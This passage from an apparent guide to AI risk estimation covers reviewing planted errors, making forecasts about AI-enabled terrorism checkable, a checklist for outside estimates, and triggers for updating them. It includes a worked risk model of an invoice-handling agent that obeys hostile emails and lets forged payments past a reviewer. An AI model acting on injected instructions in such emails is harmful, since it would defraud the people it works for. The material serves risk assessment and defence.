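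The expert also knew that some of the values might be false, which would make anyone more suspicious than usual. Murray and colleagues don't report what the expert thought of the nine genuine values. If the expert objected to none of them, the result is impressive, since someone picking three values at random would pick all three planted values only once in 220 tries. If the expert also objected to six of the nine, the result is less impressive, since someone picking nine values at random would include all three planted values 38% of the time.

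The planted errors were also large, between 20 and 65 percentage points. But together they would have changed the chance that an attack succeeds only from 6.4% to 3.9%, because two were too high and one was too low. A reviewer who looked only at the total might have missed them, which is a good reason to review each step.

A stronger experiment would use perhaps ten reviewers, give some of them a version with no planted errors, and count false alarms. It would also remove a step or a route from the model, because reviewers given a list of numbers tend to comment on the numbers, and the more serious mistake may be something missing from the list.

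### Making a forecast checkable

None of these checks works on a forecast too vague to be proved wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may occur. In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), co-author Stephen Casper defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds match those in some AI laws, and investigators could check whether an attack met them.

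Casper also expected that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. An attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction. But after an attack with a closed model, many people would call its safeguards poor because they had failed. A forecaster could avoid this problem by defining "poorly safeguarded" in advance, for example as meaning that a named testing organisation had broken the model's safeguards for less than $1,000.

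"AI-enabled" also needs a definition, since most attackers will soon use AI for something, even if only to translate a web page. A forecaster could count an attack as AI-enabled only if an official investigation finds that AI did a step the attackers could not have done themselves.

Nobody can score predictions about how the first attack will happen until there is an attack. These predictions are also all about one event, so nine correct ones would be much weaker evidence of skill than correct predictions about nine separate events. A forecaster can get earlier feedback by also predicting less serious events and giving each prediction a probability and a deadline. An invented example is "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2027, prosecutors in the US or the EU will charge someone with planning a chemical or biological attack with help from an AI model." A forecaster who makes 50 predictions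 of this kind will have a useful Brier score within two years, although it won't prove that they can forecast disasters equally well.

### A checklist for someone else's estimate

Someone who receives a finished estimate can't repeat all this work, but can ask what its author did.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What are the harm, the system, the period and the baseline? | Two readers could disagree about whether the harm had happened |
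| Does the total allow for routes that nobody listed? | The author presents a sum of scenarios as the whole risk |
| Which inputs are measurements, and which are judgements? | The estimate presents both in the same way |
| Do the tests resemble real use? | The author applies a rate from ordinary inputs to attackers |
| Can several steps fail for the same reason? | The author multiplies the steps without testing any two together |
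| Which input or assumption moves the result most? | Most of the evidence concerns something else |
| How accurate were earlier estimates by the same method? | There is no record, or only a list of successes |
| Who reviewed it, and what did they see? | The reviewer depends on the developer or saw only a summary |
| What result would show that it is wrong? | The author can't name one |
| When does it expire? | It has no date and no triggers |

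An assessor should answer the first question before the others, because none of them has a clear answer without it. The assessor should then concentrate on whatever affects the result most. An untested assumption that could triple the result may be a reason to reject an estimate, but a weak source for an input that hardly matters is not.

An estimate that passes every check will still go out of date. Participants in the workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought that new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed calendar was not enough. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers:

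- a developer releases a significantly more capable model;
- someone documents a new kind of attack;
- a new capability test produces results;
- a central assumption turns out to be false.

To notice when an assumption no longer holds, someone has to keep a list of the assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the author was. They can then check the list against incident databases, reports on criminal groups and the developer's own usage logs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise recommends concrete, observable triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help.

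The ranges assumed in an estimate can serve as triggers for revising it. The simulation for the invoice agent used ranges of 25 to 100 hostile emails a year and 5% to 20% of bad payments missed by the reviewer. If a customer receives its 101st hostile email of the year, or a monthly check with planted forgeries shows that the reviewer misses 30%, the estimate no longer applies to that customer. A trigger works only if somebody is watching for it, so the estimate also needs an expiry date.

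A developer can sometimes update an estimate without redoing all of it. If only the number of hostile emails changes, the developer can replace that term. A developer that replaces the AI model inside the agent must again measure how often the agent obeys hostile emails. It must also retest the reviewer, because different forgeries may fool the new agent.
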